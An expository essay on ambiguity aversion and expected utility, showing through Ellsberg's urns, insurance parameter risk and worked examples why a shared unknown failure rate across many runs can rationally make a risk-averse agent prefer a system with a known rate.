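# Uncertain failure rates across many trials: when an expected-utility agent should be averse to them

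## Failure rates, expected utility and ambiguity

Ambiguity aversion is the preference for a known probability over an unknown one with the same average. Decision theorists have argued since the early 1960s over whether a rational agent may have this preference. Their best-known examples concern a single event, such as one draw from an urn. The case for caution looks different when, as in many practical decisions, a long series of events all depend on one unknown probability.

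Suppose an operator must choose one of two systems and then run it 10,000 times. The failure rate, p, is the chance that a single run (an instance, or trial) fails. The operator knows from long experience that system A fails once in 1,000 runs. System B is newer, and the operator thinks it 90% likely that B never fails and 10% likely that it fails once in 100 runs. B's average rate is therefore 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, the same as A's, and the expected number of failures over 10,000 runs is ten for either system. With A, the total has a probability of about 96% of falling between 4 and 16. With B, it will almost certainly be either zero or somewhere near a hundred.

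### Utilities, bets and uncertain rates

The standard account of rational choice under uncertainty is expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome a utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is for the agent. It multiplies each utility by the probability of the outcome, adds up the products, and picks the option with the highest sum. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, trace the idea to Bernoulli in 1738 and its modern form to von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1944. Suppose a successful run of a system is worth 1 to its operator, a failed run −500, and no run 0. At a failure rate of 0.001, one run has an expected utility of 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−500) = 0.499. This is greater than 0, so the operator should run the system.

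The 90% for system B is a subjective probability, which measures how strongly the operator believes something. It isn't an observed frequency, since nobody has collected a thousand systems like B and counted how many never fail. Subjective probabilities are usually given meaning through bets. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) describes a game in which John names a price for a ticket that pays $100 if some event happens. Patrick may then either sell John the ticket at that price or make John sell it to him. Suppose John thinks the event has a probability of 0.25, so he values the ticket at $25. If he names $10, Patrick can buy the ticket for less than John thinks it is worth, and if he names $40, Patrick can make him overpay. John does best to name $25, which reveals his probability.

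The statistician Leonard Savage generalised this in 1954. He listed conditions on an agent's preferences among bets and proved that any agent who meets them behaves as if they assigned a probability to every event and a utility to every outcome, and maximised expected utility. One condition is that the agent can rank all bets consistently. Another, which Savage called the sure-thing principle, is that if two bets pay the same amount when some event happens, the size of that amount should not affect which bet the agent prefers.

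John's game works only for small stakes. With large sums, as Pawitan and Lee point out, utility is no longer linear in money and the agent becomes risk-averse, preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. For an operator, the relevant risk aversion is over the total number of failures, where each further failure lowers utility by more than the one before. Suppose k failures have a utility of −k², so that the first failure lowers utility by 1 and the second by 3. One certain failure has a utility of −1. A fair coin toss between no failures and two also averages one failure, but its expected utility is −2, so the agent prefers the certain failure.

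Describing System B requires a probability distribution over the failure rate itself. Most of what matters here about that distribution is captured by its mean, m, and its variance, v, the average squared distance from the mean. For A, m is 0.001 and v is zero. For B, m is also 0.001, but v is 0.000009, which gives a standard deviation of 0.003, three times the mean. This spread is the operator's rate uncertainty.

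Assigning probabilities to probabilities may look suspect to anyone who takes a probability to be a degree of belief, because it seems to mean being unsure of one's own opinion. Mosleh and Bier (1996), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, say that theorists, including de Finetti, have long disagreed about the practice. The decision analyst Ronald Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, offers a way to make sense of it. He treats the uncertain quantity as a "definitive number", the number that the agent would adopt as its probability on learning it. For example, an operator who learned that B's rate was 0.01 would give the next run a 1% chance of failing. The operator is then uncertain about a fact that bears on the run, and can have beliefs about it as about any other fact.

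### Ellsberg's two urns

Some people who think carefully about unknown probabilities violate Savage's conditions. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity and the Savage Axioms*, described a hypothetical experiment with two urns of 100 balls each. Urn I contains red and black balls, but the subject doesn't know the proportion, and the number of red balls could be anything from 0 to 100. Urn II contains 50 of each. The subject wins $100 if a ball of the named colour is drawn and nothing otherwise.

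Most people do not care whether they bet on red or black, whichever urn they draw from. But they prefer to draw from Urn II whether the bet is on red or on black. A smaller group prefers Urn I for both bets.

No single subjective probability fits the majority's choices. Let r be the subject's probability of drawing red from Urn I, so black has probability 1 − r.

- Preferring Urn II for the bet on red means that 1/2 > r.
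- Preferring Urn II for the bet on black means that 1/2 > 1 − r, and so r > 1/2.

These cannot both be true. The minority's choices lead to the same contradiction with the inequality signs reversed. Risk aversion cannot explain either pattern, because all the bets have the same two prizes, $100 and nothing. The bet with the higher probability of winning therefore has the higher expected utility, whatever the shape of the utility function.

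Ellsberg thought the urns differed in the quality of the subject's information, which depends on how much there is, how reliable it is, and whether its sources agree. He called a situation ambiguous when this information is so poor that the subject has little confidence in any one set of probabilities. In his view, people in such situations act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, though they do not actually expect the worst. When he let people suppose that they had drawn one red and one black ball from Urn I, they became less reluctant to bet on it but mostly still preferred Urn II.

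Ellsberg's subjects were sophisticated colleagues, whom he questioned informally. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to Savage's conditions, or said they would. Others broke them and stood by their choices after thinking it over, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last tried him. The experiments that Machina and Siniscalchi survey found the same general pattern among students, business owners, actuaries and executives. The pattern depends on the stakes and the odds. In one study they describe, which included professional actuaries, people pricing insurance were averse to ambiguity about unlikely losses, and less so as the losses became more likely. With small chances of a gain, several experiments found a liking for ambiguity instead. A rare system failure is an unlikely loss, and aversion to ambiguity tends to be strongest for such losses.

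Howard Raiffa argued against this preference in a 1961 reply to Ellsberg. Suppose a fraction r of the balls in Urn I are red. If you toss a fair coin to decide whether to bet on red or black, and then draw from Urn I, your chance of winning is r/2 + (1 − r)/2, which is one half whatever the urn contains. Someone who can do this has no reason to pay extra for Urn II. Machina and Siniscalchi give the argument for another of Ellsberg's urns, but it carries over easily to these two.

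This argument is good where it applies, but it requires that the subject be free to choose a colour. In Ellsberg's set-up the offer fixes the colour, and he acknowledged that people might answer differently if they could choose. Machina and Siniscalchi report a similar reservation from Brewer, who argued in 1963 that the rationality of the preference depends on whether the subject may bet on either an event or its opposite. The operator of system B cannot toss a coin to decide whether failures or successes will do the damage, so any argument for treating A and B alike must be a different one.

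### One run of system B

For a single run, expected utility supplies that argument in two lines. Write U(F) for the utility of a failed run and U(S) for the utility of a successful one. If the failure rate is p, the expected utility of one run is

p × U(F) + (1 − p) × U(S).

This is a straight line in p, so averaging it over all the rates that the operator thinks possible gives

m × U(F) + (1 − m) × U(S).

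The variance of the failure rate does not affect expected utility here. With the utilities used earlier, B is worth 1 if it never fails, and 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−500) = −4.01 if it fails once in 100 runs. Weighting these values by their probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, gives 0.499, which is also the value of A. Making a failure ten thousand times worse would lower both values by the same amount.

Howard reached the same conclusion using the example of nuclear power plant failures. He argued that the probability assigned to a single occurrence should be the mean of the distribution rather than the median, which some had suggested. The median of system B's possible failure rates is zero, so an operator who used it would treat B as perfectly safe despite believing there was a one-in-ten chance that it was not.

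The calculation treats a two-stage gamble (first which rate B has, then whether the run fails) as equivalent to a one-stage gamble with the combined probability, which some people do not accept. Machina and Siniscalchi cite a 2007 experiment by Halevy in which the subjects who treated two-stage gambles this way, when all the probabilities were known, were typically also indifferent to ambiguity. This suggests that people depart from expected utility at this step, though it does not settle who is right. Anyone who wants to prefer A to B for a single run has to explain why the two stages should not be combined. Baron (2017), in *Uncertainty and Probability within Utilitarian Theory*, sees no reason to keep them separate, and argues that the distinction between ambiguity and risk is a matter of perception that the theory does not need.

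Howard held, however, that the mean is enough only when the operator must decide without further information. Suppose that the operator could learn B's true failure rate before the run and decline to run it if the rate was too high. B would then be worth 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, for an expected value of 0.9, against 0.499 for A, whose rate the operator already knows. Uncertainty about B's rate is now an advantage, because the operator can learn the rate and act on it. If the operator can do neither, describing the spread in detail achieves little. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* (2008) argues, against official guidance urging risk analysts to quantify their uncertainty about probabilities, that doing so often has no value of information.

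### From one run to many

The result for one run fits the economist Frank Knight's 1921 claim that his distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty makes no difference to conduct when only a single instance is at issue. Knight thought that a man facing an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportion would have to bet as if the chances were equal. Ellsberg's subjects did not behave this way. Knight's claim is still correct about what expected utility implies, but the restriction to a single instance matters.

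John Maynard Keynes saw why in the same year, as Machina and Siniscalchi recount. Someone who knows nothing about the mix of 100 red and black balls in an urn might treat every number of red balls from 0 to 100 as equally likely, or might treat each ball separately as equally likely to be red or black. Both assumptions give red a probability of one half on a single draw, but they give different probabilities for the results of several draws. If the person draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, the chance of two reds is 0.335 under the first assumption and 0.2525 under the second, compared with 0.25 for an urn known to be half red.

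Howard's paper gives the general version for exchangeable trials, where the probability of a series of results depends on how many failures it contains and not on their order. The chance of a given number of failures in n such trials depends on the first n moments of the distribution over p, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ. A and B have the same average p, so a single trial is equally likely to fail under either. Their averages of p² differ, so the chance that two trials both fail is one in a million for A and one in 100,000 for B.

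The two systems offer the same prospects for one run but different prospects for two or more. This difference alone does not mean that the operator should prefer A. If every failure does the same harm, only the expected total of ten failures matters, and A and B remain equally good. They would also be equally good if B's rate were drawn afresh for each run, with the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, because B's failures would then follow the same pattern as A's. The choice also depends on whether the operator can stop. B's first failure proves that its rate is 0.01, and an operator who can switch it off at that point avoids nearly all of the hundred failures expected at that rate.

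## Why a shared unknown rate matters over many trials

Each run of system B is evidence about the others because they all share an unknown failure rate, which a single failure would reveal. A failure of system A provides no such evidence about its other runs. Although no run of B causes another to fail, the shared rate makes B's total number of failures far more variable than A's over a long series.

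### The variance of the total

K is the number of failures in n runs. If each run scores 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, K is the sum of the n scores. Each score has an expected value of m, so K has an expected value of nm, however uncertain the rate is. For both A and B, this is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10.

The variance of a sum equals the sum of its parts' variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair of different parts. Covariance measures how much two quantities move together. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages.

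- For a single run, the score is 0 or 1, so squaring it changes nothing and the average square is m. The variance is m − m², or m(1 − m). The uncertainty about p makes no difference to it.
- For two different runs, the product of the scores is 1 only if both runs fail. At a known rate p the chance of this is p², and the average of p² over the operator's distribution is m² + v. Subtracting m² leaves a covariance of v.

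There are n runs and n(n − 1) ordered pairs of runs, and so

variance of K = nm(1 − m) + n(n − 1)v.

The first term is the variance K would have if the operator knew the rate to be m. The second comes entirely from uncertainty about the rate. It grows roughly with the square of n because it depends on the number of pairs of runs, which roughly quadruples when the number of runs doubles.

For A, v is zero and the variance is 9.99, so the standard deviation is about 3.2 failures. For B, the second term adds 99,990,000 × 0.000009, or about 900, which brings the variance to 909.9 and the standard deviation to about 30.2. The correlation between any two runs of B is only 0.009, too small to notice in a handful of runs. But it enters the sum once for every pair of runs, so the second term equals the first at 112 runs and is about ninety times as large at 10,000.

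### Why more runs do not average the uncertainty away

It is tempting to think that a long series must be safer, run for run, than a short one. By the law of large numbers, the observed share of failures settles near the true failure rate as the runs mount up. This holds for B too, but the rate in question is either 0 or 0.01, and the operator does not know which. Dividing K by n divides its variance by n², so the variance of the observed share is

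m(1 − m)/n + (1 − 1/n)v.

As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second approaches v. *Resolving the Ellsberg Paradox by Assuming that People Evaluate Repetitive Sampling* (Schneeweiss, 1999) gives an equivalent formula for the average winnings over repeated draws from an Ellsberg urn.

Actuaries distinguish process risk, the randomness of individual claims, from parameter risk, the uncertainty about the numbers in their models, such as the claim rate. Venter and Sahasrabuddhe (2015), in *A Note on Parameter Risk*, compare parameter risk to an old fable about a trader who buys eggs at 10 cents each, sells them at a dollar a dozen, and hopes to make up the difference on volume. He loses 20 cents on every dozen, so selling more only increases his loss. An insurer that models only process risk will conclude that its large portfolios carry almost no risk, and may then sell more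 of the policies it has mispriced.

The same paper warns against trying to fix this by adding extra spread to the model of the claims themselves. That spread is also process risk, so it averages out as the volume grows. The equivalent mistake with system B would be to simulate a deployment by drawing a new failure rate for each run, 0 nine times in ten and 0.01 otherwise. The simulated totals would then look just like A's. A correct simulation draws the rate once per deployment and uses it for all 10,000 runs.

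Life insurers face a purer form of this problem, because a medical advance or an environmental change can alter the death rate of a whole population. Milevsky, Promislow and Young (2006) show in *Killing the Law of Large Numbers* that, in a simplified case, as the number of policies grows, the risk per policy approaches zero if the insurer knows the death rate and a constant above zero if it does not. For B, the comparable figure is the standard deviation of K divided by the number of runs, which approaches 0.003 as the number of runs grows.

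*Financial Valuation of Mortality Risk via the Instantaneous Sharpe Ratio* (Milevsky, Promislow and Young, 2007), a companion paper, prices this remaining risk. It studies contracts that pay $1 to anyone still alive at a set date, sold by an insurer that demands a fixed amount of extra return for each unit of standard deviation. As the insurer sells more contracts, the extra charge per customer falls toward zero if the death rate is known, but some charge always remains if the rate is uncertain. The insurer could cancel the risk by also selling life insurance to people who share the same death rate, since life insurance pays out when they die and the original contracts pay out when they live. An operator who runs only system B has no such offsetting business.

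This insurer dislikes standard deviation by assumption, but an expected-utility agent need not. Whether the wider spread of B's total makes B worse for such an agent depends on how the agent values totals.

### From the spread of rates to expected utility

Let U(k) be the utility of k failures in n runs, and let g(p) be the expected utility of those runs if their failure rate is known to be p. An operator who is unsure of the rate averages g(p) over the rates they think possible, weighted by probability. For a single run, g is a straight line, so only the mean rate matters. For two or more runs, g can curve, and uncertainty about the rate lowers expected utility if g is concave.

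To see how g curves, suppose each run has its own failure rate. If one run's rate rises by a small amount e and the others stay fixed, there is an extra probability e that this run fails instead of succeeding. Expected utility therefore changes by e times the average of U(J + 1) − U(J), where J is the number of failures among the other runs. This average does not depend on the run's own rate, so expected utility is linear in each rate when the others are held fixed.

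Any bend must therefore come from raising the rates of two runs together. Let L be the number of failures among the remaining n − 2 runs. If just one of the two runs fails, utility changes by U(L + 1) − U(L). If the other fails as well, it changes by a further U(L + 2) − U(L + 1). The interaction between the two runs is the second change minus the first, which is the second difference U(L + 2) − 2U(L + 1) + U(L). Raising the shared rate raises the rates of all n runs at once, so the second derivative of g, which measures its bend, collects one such interaction from every ordered pair:

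g″(p) = n(n − 1) × the average of [U(L + 2) − 2U(L + 1) + U(L)].

The average weights each possible value of L by its probability at rate p. The multiplier n(n − 1) is the count of pairs that appeared in the variance.

This is a standard result. The textbook chapter *Bernstein Polynomials* proves a more general version by direct differentiation, for a family of polynomials that S. N. Bernstein introduced in 1912 and that includes g. *Serialization Tax in Shared-Latent Exchangeable Decisions* (2026) applies the formula to a count of events with one shared unknown rate. Halevy and Feltkamp (2005), in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty Aversion*, write out the case of two draws from an urn, where the only second difference is the one over zero, one and two wins.

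Now suppose that the operator is risk-averse over totals, with each further failure doing more harm than the last. Every second difference is then negative, and so is any average of them. With two or more runs, g″(p) is therefore negative at every rate between 0 and 1. This makes g concave, which means that a straight line between two points on the curve lies below it. The expected utility of B, 0.9 × g(0) + 0.1 × g(0.01), is a point on the line from g(0) to g(0.01), directly below g(0.001). The operator therefore does better with a known rate of 0.001. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, which holds for a concave curve and any distribution of rates.

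The argument also covers changes from one uncertain distribution to a wider one. A mean-preserving spread replaces some possible rates with gambles over higher and lower rates that have the same average. Suppose the operator learns that B, if it fails at all, is equally likely to do so at a rate of 0.005 or 0.015, rather than at 0.01. B's average rate is still 0.001, but the average of g(0.005) and g(0.015) is below g(0.01), so B is now worse. If U is only weakly concave, with some failures doing exactly as much harm as the one before, a mean-preserving spread may leave expected utility unchanged but still cannot raise it.

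However, two distributions can have the same mean and different variances without either being a mean-preserving spread of the other, and for some concave utilities the one with the larger variance may be better. When U is quadratic, the variance alone determines which is better, because the second differences are all equal and g″ is constant. Uncertainty about the rate then changes expected utility by exactly g″v/2.

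### Systems A and B with a rising loss

Suppose that K failures cause a loss of K + 0.01K², and let utility be minus the loss. The first failure adds 1.01 to the loss and the hundredth adds 2.99, so the harm from each additional failure roughly triples over the first hundred. Other loss functions would give different figures, but the expected loss for this one is easy to calculate by hand because the mean of K² is the variance of K plus the square of its mean.

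- For A, the expected loss is 10 + 0.01 × (9.99 + 100), or about 11.1.
- For B, it is 10 + 0.01 × (909.9 + 100), or about 20.1.

If B never fails, the loss is zero. If its rate is 0.01, K has a mean of 100 and a variance of 99, so the expected loss is 100 + 0.01 × (99 + 10,000), or about 201. The chance of this rate is one in ten, so B's overall expected loss is about 20.1. For the version of B whose nonzero rate is either 0.005 or 0.015, the same calculation gives 22.6.

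The harm done by rate uncertainty can be measured by B's equivalent known rate, which is the known failure rate that would be exactly as bad. At a known rate q, the expected loss from 10,000 runs is 10,100q + 999,900q². This equals B's expected loss of 20.1 when q is about 0.0017, or 17 expected failures. The operator should therefore prefer B to a system known to fail at a rate of 0.002, but should prefer a system known to fail at 0.0015 to B. The system with the 0.0015 rate has an expected loss of only 17.4, even though it has 15 expected failures and B has 10.

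B's equivalent known rate depends on the loss function and on the length of the series. The table shows how it varies with length for the same loss function.

| Runs | Expected failures (A and B) | Standard deviation, A | Standard deviation, B | Expected loss, A | Expected loss, B | B's equivalent known rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0010 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.101 | 0.102 | 0.0010 |
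| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 0.0011 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 30.2 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 0.0017 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10.0 | 300 | 201 | 1,101 | 0.0029 |

At 1,000 runs, B's total has three times the standard deviation of A's, but their expected losses differ by less than a tenth. If B is the bad kind, it will fail about ten times, which is too few for the squared part of the loss to matter much. At 100,000 runs, the bad kind fails about a thousand times, and B's expected loss is more than five times A's. A large spread in the total therefore raises the expected loss substantially only if it includes totals at which each further failure adds noticeably more loss. For still longer series, the squared part outweighs the rest, so the equivalent known rate levels off at about 0.0032, the square root of the average of p².

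### The conditions behind the result

The derivation used four conditions. Removing any one of them can make A and B equally good, or make B the better choice.

- The runs share one unknown rate, and fail independently once that rate is known. If B's rate were drawn afresh for each run, the expected loss would be 11.1, as for A. Fixed differences between the runs do not create the problem either. Suppose the operator knows that 1,000 of the 10,000 runs will fail at a rate of 0.01 and the others never. The variance of the total is then 9.9, slightly less than A's. A theorem that Hoeffding proved in 1956, which *Serialization Tax in Shared-Latent Exchangeable Decisions* uses in its proof, implies that such a mixture can never do worse than the same number of independent runs at the average rate, provided that utility is concave. Rates that are only partly shared fall somewhere between these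 cases and system B.
- There are at least two runs. With one run, n(n − 1) is zero.
- Utility is curved over the total number of failures. If the loss were simply K, it would average 10 for either system. If each further failure did less harm than the one before, g would bend upwards and B would be the better choice.
- The operator commits to all the runs in advance. Suppose instead that the operator can start with B and switch to A for the remaining runs as soon as B fails. Nine times in ten there are no failures at all. Otherwise there is one failure of B and about ten of A, for a loss of about 12. The expected loss is therefore about 1.2, against 11.1 for using A throughout.

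The last condition matters most here because dropping it changes B from the much worse choice to the much better one. Halevy and Feltkamp likewise list the lack of any chance to learn between repetitions as a limitation of applying this kind of result to a series.

### Why expected utility still holds

None of the four conditions weakens the theory. The operator has a single probability distribution over B's rate and combines it with the chance of failure at each rate to get a probability for each total number of failures from 0 to 10,000. With B, there is a 90% chance of no failures and a nearly 10% chance of more than fifty. With A, the chance of no failures is about 1 in 22,000, and the chance of more than fifty is negligible. The operator then assigns each total a utility and picks the system with the higher expected utility. Choosing A is like preferring one certain failure to a coin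 toss between none and two, and it satisfies all of Savage's axioms, including the sure-thing principle.

Ellsberg's subjects could not defend their choices this way, because each of their bets had only two possible prizes. The operator faces 10,001 possible totals, and their probabilities differ between the two systems even though the average total is the same.

The two kinds of preference can look alike to an observer. The operator would turn down B for a system known to fail at a rate of 0.0015 because the whole series of runs with B is as bad as a series with a known rate of 0.0017. The operator still thinks that any one run of B has a 0.001 chance of failing, and so should value a ticket that pays $100 if the first run fails at 10 cents, the same as for a system with a known rate of 0.001. An observer who saw only the choice might wrongly conclude that the operator believes B's failure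 rate is above 0.0015, or has inflated the rate because it is unknown.

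## Using repeated trials to explain ambiguity aversion

Several decision theorists have proposed that Ellsberg's subjects, like the operator who turns down system B, are averse to risk over a total rather than to ambiguity. According to this repeated-trials argument, people who prefer the urn with the known mix have more than one draw in mind, perhaps without realising it, and a risk-averse person who expects several draws from one urn has good reason to want a known mix. Gordon Hazen made an early version of the argument in a 1992 chapter, *Decision versus Policy*. As Halevy and Feltkamp describe his result, a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser who faces Ellsberg's choice more than once will avoid the ambiguous urn.

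Ellsberg's subjects, however, were betting on a single draw. When there are several draws, the preference for the known urn follows from how a shared unknown rate affects the total. It is much harder to use this result to explain the same preference when there is only one draw.

### Two draws from the same urn

Halevy and Feltkamp start with two draws, the smallest number for which their explanation works. Alice picks one of Ellsberg's urns and bets on red. The experimenter draws a ball from that urn, puts it back, draws again, and pays her $100 for each red ball. If she picks the urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, she wins nothing with probability 1/4, $100 with probability 1/2, and $200 with probability 1/4.

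Suppose Alice thinks every number of red balls from 0 to 100 is equally likely in the unknown urn. As in Keynes's example, the chance of two reds is then about 1/3. The chance of two blacks is the same, which leaves about a 1/3 chance of drawing one of each and winning $100. Both urns pay $100 on average, but the extreme results are more likely with the unknown urn. Alice will therefore prefer the known urn if she is risk-averse, prefer the unknown urn if she likes risk, and be indifferent if she is risk-neutral. The same figures hold for bets on black, so a risk-averse Alice makes the choices that Ellsberg reported even though she gives red an even chance on any one draw.

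The gap widens with more draws. Over ten draws from the known urn, Alice's chance of winning nothing is 1 in 1,024. With the unknown urn, every number of wins from 0 to 10 is about equally likely, so her chance of winning nothing is about 1 in 11. Halevy and Feltkamp also show that the argument holds if the two draws come from different urns whose unknown mixes are positively correlated.

The argument requires Alice to bet on the same colour each time. Halevy and Feltkamp note that alternating between red and black reverses the result. If the share of red balls is p and Alice bets on red and then on black, she wins both bets with probability p(1 − p), which averages about 1/6.

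| Winnings from two draws | Known urn | Unknown urn, same colour twice | Unknown urn, one bet on each colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| $100 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| $200 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

If Alice can alternate colours, a mix that hurts her bets on one colour helps her bets on the other, so if she is risk-averse she should choose the unknown urn. She prefers the known urn only when she has to bet on the same colour every time. The operator of system B is always in that position, because every failure is a loss and the operator cannot bet on failure for half of the runs.

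Halevy and Feltkamp then prove a theorem about bets with more than two possible payoffs. If a risk-averse agent likes two bets equally when each covers two draws, then, under a condition on the bets, the agent prefers to have the bet for each draw chosen separately at random. The two draws may then fall under different bets, which is less risky than having both under the same one.

The condition is that whenever the two bets differ, one offers better odds, so that anyone who wants more money would choose it. Bets on red and black meet this condition, since red is better when most balls are red and worse when most are black. The theorem can fail for bets that differ only in their spread. In Halevy and Feltkamp's counterexample, one bet pays 2 or 3 in one state and 1 or 4 in another, and the other bet does the reverse. A risk-averse agent with a suitable utility function then prefers to stay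 with one bet. This exception cannot arise for runs that either fail or succeed, because a lower failure rate is always better, but it could arise if failures varied in severity.

### How much the known urn is worth

Risk aversion can justify giving up only a limited amount of expected winnings for the known urn. Suppose Alice must choose between the unknown urn and a known urn with only 42 red balls. Two draws from this known urn pay nothing with probability 0.336 and $200 with probability 0.176. The unknown urn is slightly less likely to pay nothing and much more likely to pay $200, so Alice should choose it however risk-averse she is. She should therefore never give up as many as eight of the 50 red balls, or $16 of expected winnings over the two draws, to avoid the unknown mix.

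This limit assumes that Alice thinks every mix equally likely. If her beliefs need only treat red and black alike, the known urn could have as few as 29 red balls before every risk-averse agent would reject it. This extreme occurs when Alice thinks the unknown urn is either all red or all black. Longer series also allow a larger premium. With ten draws, someone who cared only about winning at least once would prefer a known urn with 22 red balls to one whose mixes are all equally likely.

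Alice strictly prefers the known urn with 50 red balls to the unknown urn if there is any chance of a second draw, because she is indifferent between them when there is only one draw and strictly prefers the known urn when there are two. Halevy and Feltkamp add that the premium shrinks as the chance of a second draw falls.

The amount Alice should give up to avoid the unknown urn can be very small. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a second draw, and she is so risk-averse that a second $100 is worth nothing to her. She should then give up less than a tenth of a percentage point of her chance of winning each draw, which is worth about eight cents on a $100 bet. A slight chance of a second draw can explain why she slightly prefers the known urn, but not why she would pay several dollars to draw from it. Explaining that would take a larger chance of repetition or a much longer series.

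### The average gain over a long series

Schneeweiss suggests that people who consider a bet imagine playing it many times and think about their average gain. He gives them the utility function (1 + a)x − ax², where x is the average gain per draw, the prize is one euro, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the degree of risk aversion. If the average gain has mean μ and variance σ², expected utility is

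μ + aμ(1 − μ) − aσ².

With a single draw, *x* is 0 or 1, so *x*² equals *x* and expected utility depends only on the chance of winning. Over a long series, σ² approaches zero if the mix is known. If the mix is unknown, σ² approaches the variance of the winning rate, which lowers expected utility by *a* times that variance.

Schneeweiss applies this mainly to another of Ellsberg's examples, a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. But if yellow also wins, most prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". For a single draw, this violates the sure-thing principle, because making yellow a winning color changes both bets in the same way.

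The pattern makes sense for a long series. Red wins a third of the time, while black could win anywhere from never to two thirds of the time. If yellow also wins, a bet on black or yellow wins two thirds of the time, while a bet on red or yellow could win anywhere from a third of the time to always. If the agent's beliefs treat black and yellow alike, the bet with the known rate is better in both pairs, and by the same margin. This does not violate the sure-thing principle, because over a series the payments for yellow are added to whatever the other draws pay, and the value of an extra euro depends on the rest of the total.

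The margin is small here too. Consider an urn of 90 balls and an agent who has the most risk-averse version of Schneeweiss's utility function and thinks every split between black and yellow equally likely. This agent would switch from red to black once there were 28 or fewer red balls. Schneeweiss observes that Ellsberg also expected people to switch at some point. Someone who judged each bet only by its worst case would stay with red as long as the urn held any red balls, since the rest might all be yellow.

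### Suspicion and missing connections

Hazen and Robert Bordley, then at General Motors Research Laboratories, examined two other ways that someone who maximises expected utility can appear not to. *SSB and Weighted Linear Utility As Expected Utility with Suspicion* (Bordley and Hazen, 1991) considers an agent who treats the consequences of an event as evidence about how likely the event is. For example, someone offered a prize for drawing a red ball might suspect that whoever filled the urn left out the red ones.

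Suppose such a person starts with an even chance of red. When they hear that red wins, they multiply the chance of winning by 0.8 and rescale so that the chances of winning and losing add up to one. The chance of winning is now 0.4/0.9, or about 44%. If black wins instead, the same reasoning gives a 44% chance of black. This person has no reason to be suspicious of a known urn, so they prefer it for either colour, even for a single draw and without risk aversion.

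Bordley and Hazen show that a suspicious agent may act like someone who follows weighted linear utility, a rival to expected utility in which a weight multiplies each outcome's probability, as the 0.8 does here. The agent may also appear to follow skew-symmetric bilinear utility (the "SSB" of the title), a more general theory that compares options in pairs.

Suspicion lowers the average winning rate a person expects, whereas the repeated-trials argument keeps the average the same and depends on the spread around it. A suspicious operator would expect system B to fail more than once in 1,000 runs, and so would prefer A even for a single run. The two explanations also predict different results when people can choose their own colour after someone else has filled the urn, because this should remove most of the suspicion but doesn't reduce the spread.

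The second paper is closer to the repeated-trials argument. Bordley and Hazen (1992), in *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations*, start from Savage's point that people make decisions in limited settings, which he called small worlds. His axioms support maximising expected utility when the agent takes every uncertainty into account, but they support maximising it within one small world alone only if the gambles there are independent of the gambles elsewhere in the agent's life.

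Suppose a farmer thinks heavy rain is as likely as heads on a coin toss, and he will lose his crop if it rains. He would rather have $100 if it rains than $100 if the coin lands heads, because the money would come when he most needs it. Someone who didn't know about the crop might conclude that he treats equal probabilities unequally. Bordley and Hazen show that hidden connections like this can make someone who follows Savage's axioms appear to use several other rules, including one based on disappointment and one based on means and variances.

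The repeated-trials argument can be seen as a special case of this. A single draw is the small world, and the unknown mix connects it to other draws that the observer has left out. But in general, the connected uncertainty doesn't have to come from repeats of the same trial. The connection can also make a gamble more attractive, as it does for the farmer.

### From many draws back to one

Schneeweiss admits that his explanation replaces one departure from rationality with another. On his account, Ellsberg's subjects don't violate the sure-thing principle, but they overlook that there will be only one draw. He thinks they do this subconsciously, because decisions in ordinary life usually have repeated effects.

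He gives the example of an entrepreneur choosing between two firms. The established firm's profits vary a lot from year to year around a known average. The new firm's profits will hardly vary, but nobody yet knows their level. Suppose both firms have the same expected profit, the standard deviation of the established firm's yearly profit is 30, and the entrepreneur's uncertainty about the new firm's profit level has a standard deviation of 10. For one year, the new firm is the safer investment. Over nine years, the average yearly profit is equally risky for both firms, since 30 divided by the square root of nine is 10. Over longer periods, the established firm is safer. The entrepreneur can't avoid the risk by selling after a bad first year, because by then everyone will know that the new firm's profits are low and its shares will have lost value.

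Halevy and Feltkamp offer a similar explanation based on what the game theorist Robert Aumann calls rule rationality. On this view, people follow simple rules that work well in the situations they usually meet, and keep following them in unusual situations where they work less well. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Most people refuse very unequal offers even when they will play only once, although a small amount is better than nothing. Refusing bad offers builds a useful reputation among people who deal with each other regularly, and players may carry that habit into the one-off game.

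Halevy and Feltkamp argue that people usually face bundles of related risks. Many parts of a used car can fail, for example, and the car's general condition affects the chance of each fault. The buyer takes on all these risks at once, so a risk-averse buyer should care about not knowing the car's condition. A person used to such choices might learn the rule of avoiding unknown odds and then apply it to Ellsberg's urn. Halevy and Feltkamp claim only that this rule is rational for bundles. They allow that applying it to a single draw may be a product of limited reasoning or a plain error.

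The repeated-trials argument therefore justifies the operator's choice of A over B, because B's 10,000 runs are real and share a failure rate. For a subject who faces a single draw, it at most explains why the subject mistakenly prefers the known urn. A subject who acts on that preference only to break a tie loses nothing, but one who pays $5 to switch to the known urn gets nothing for the money, by the standard of expected utility.

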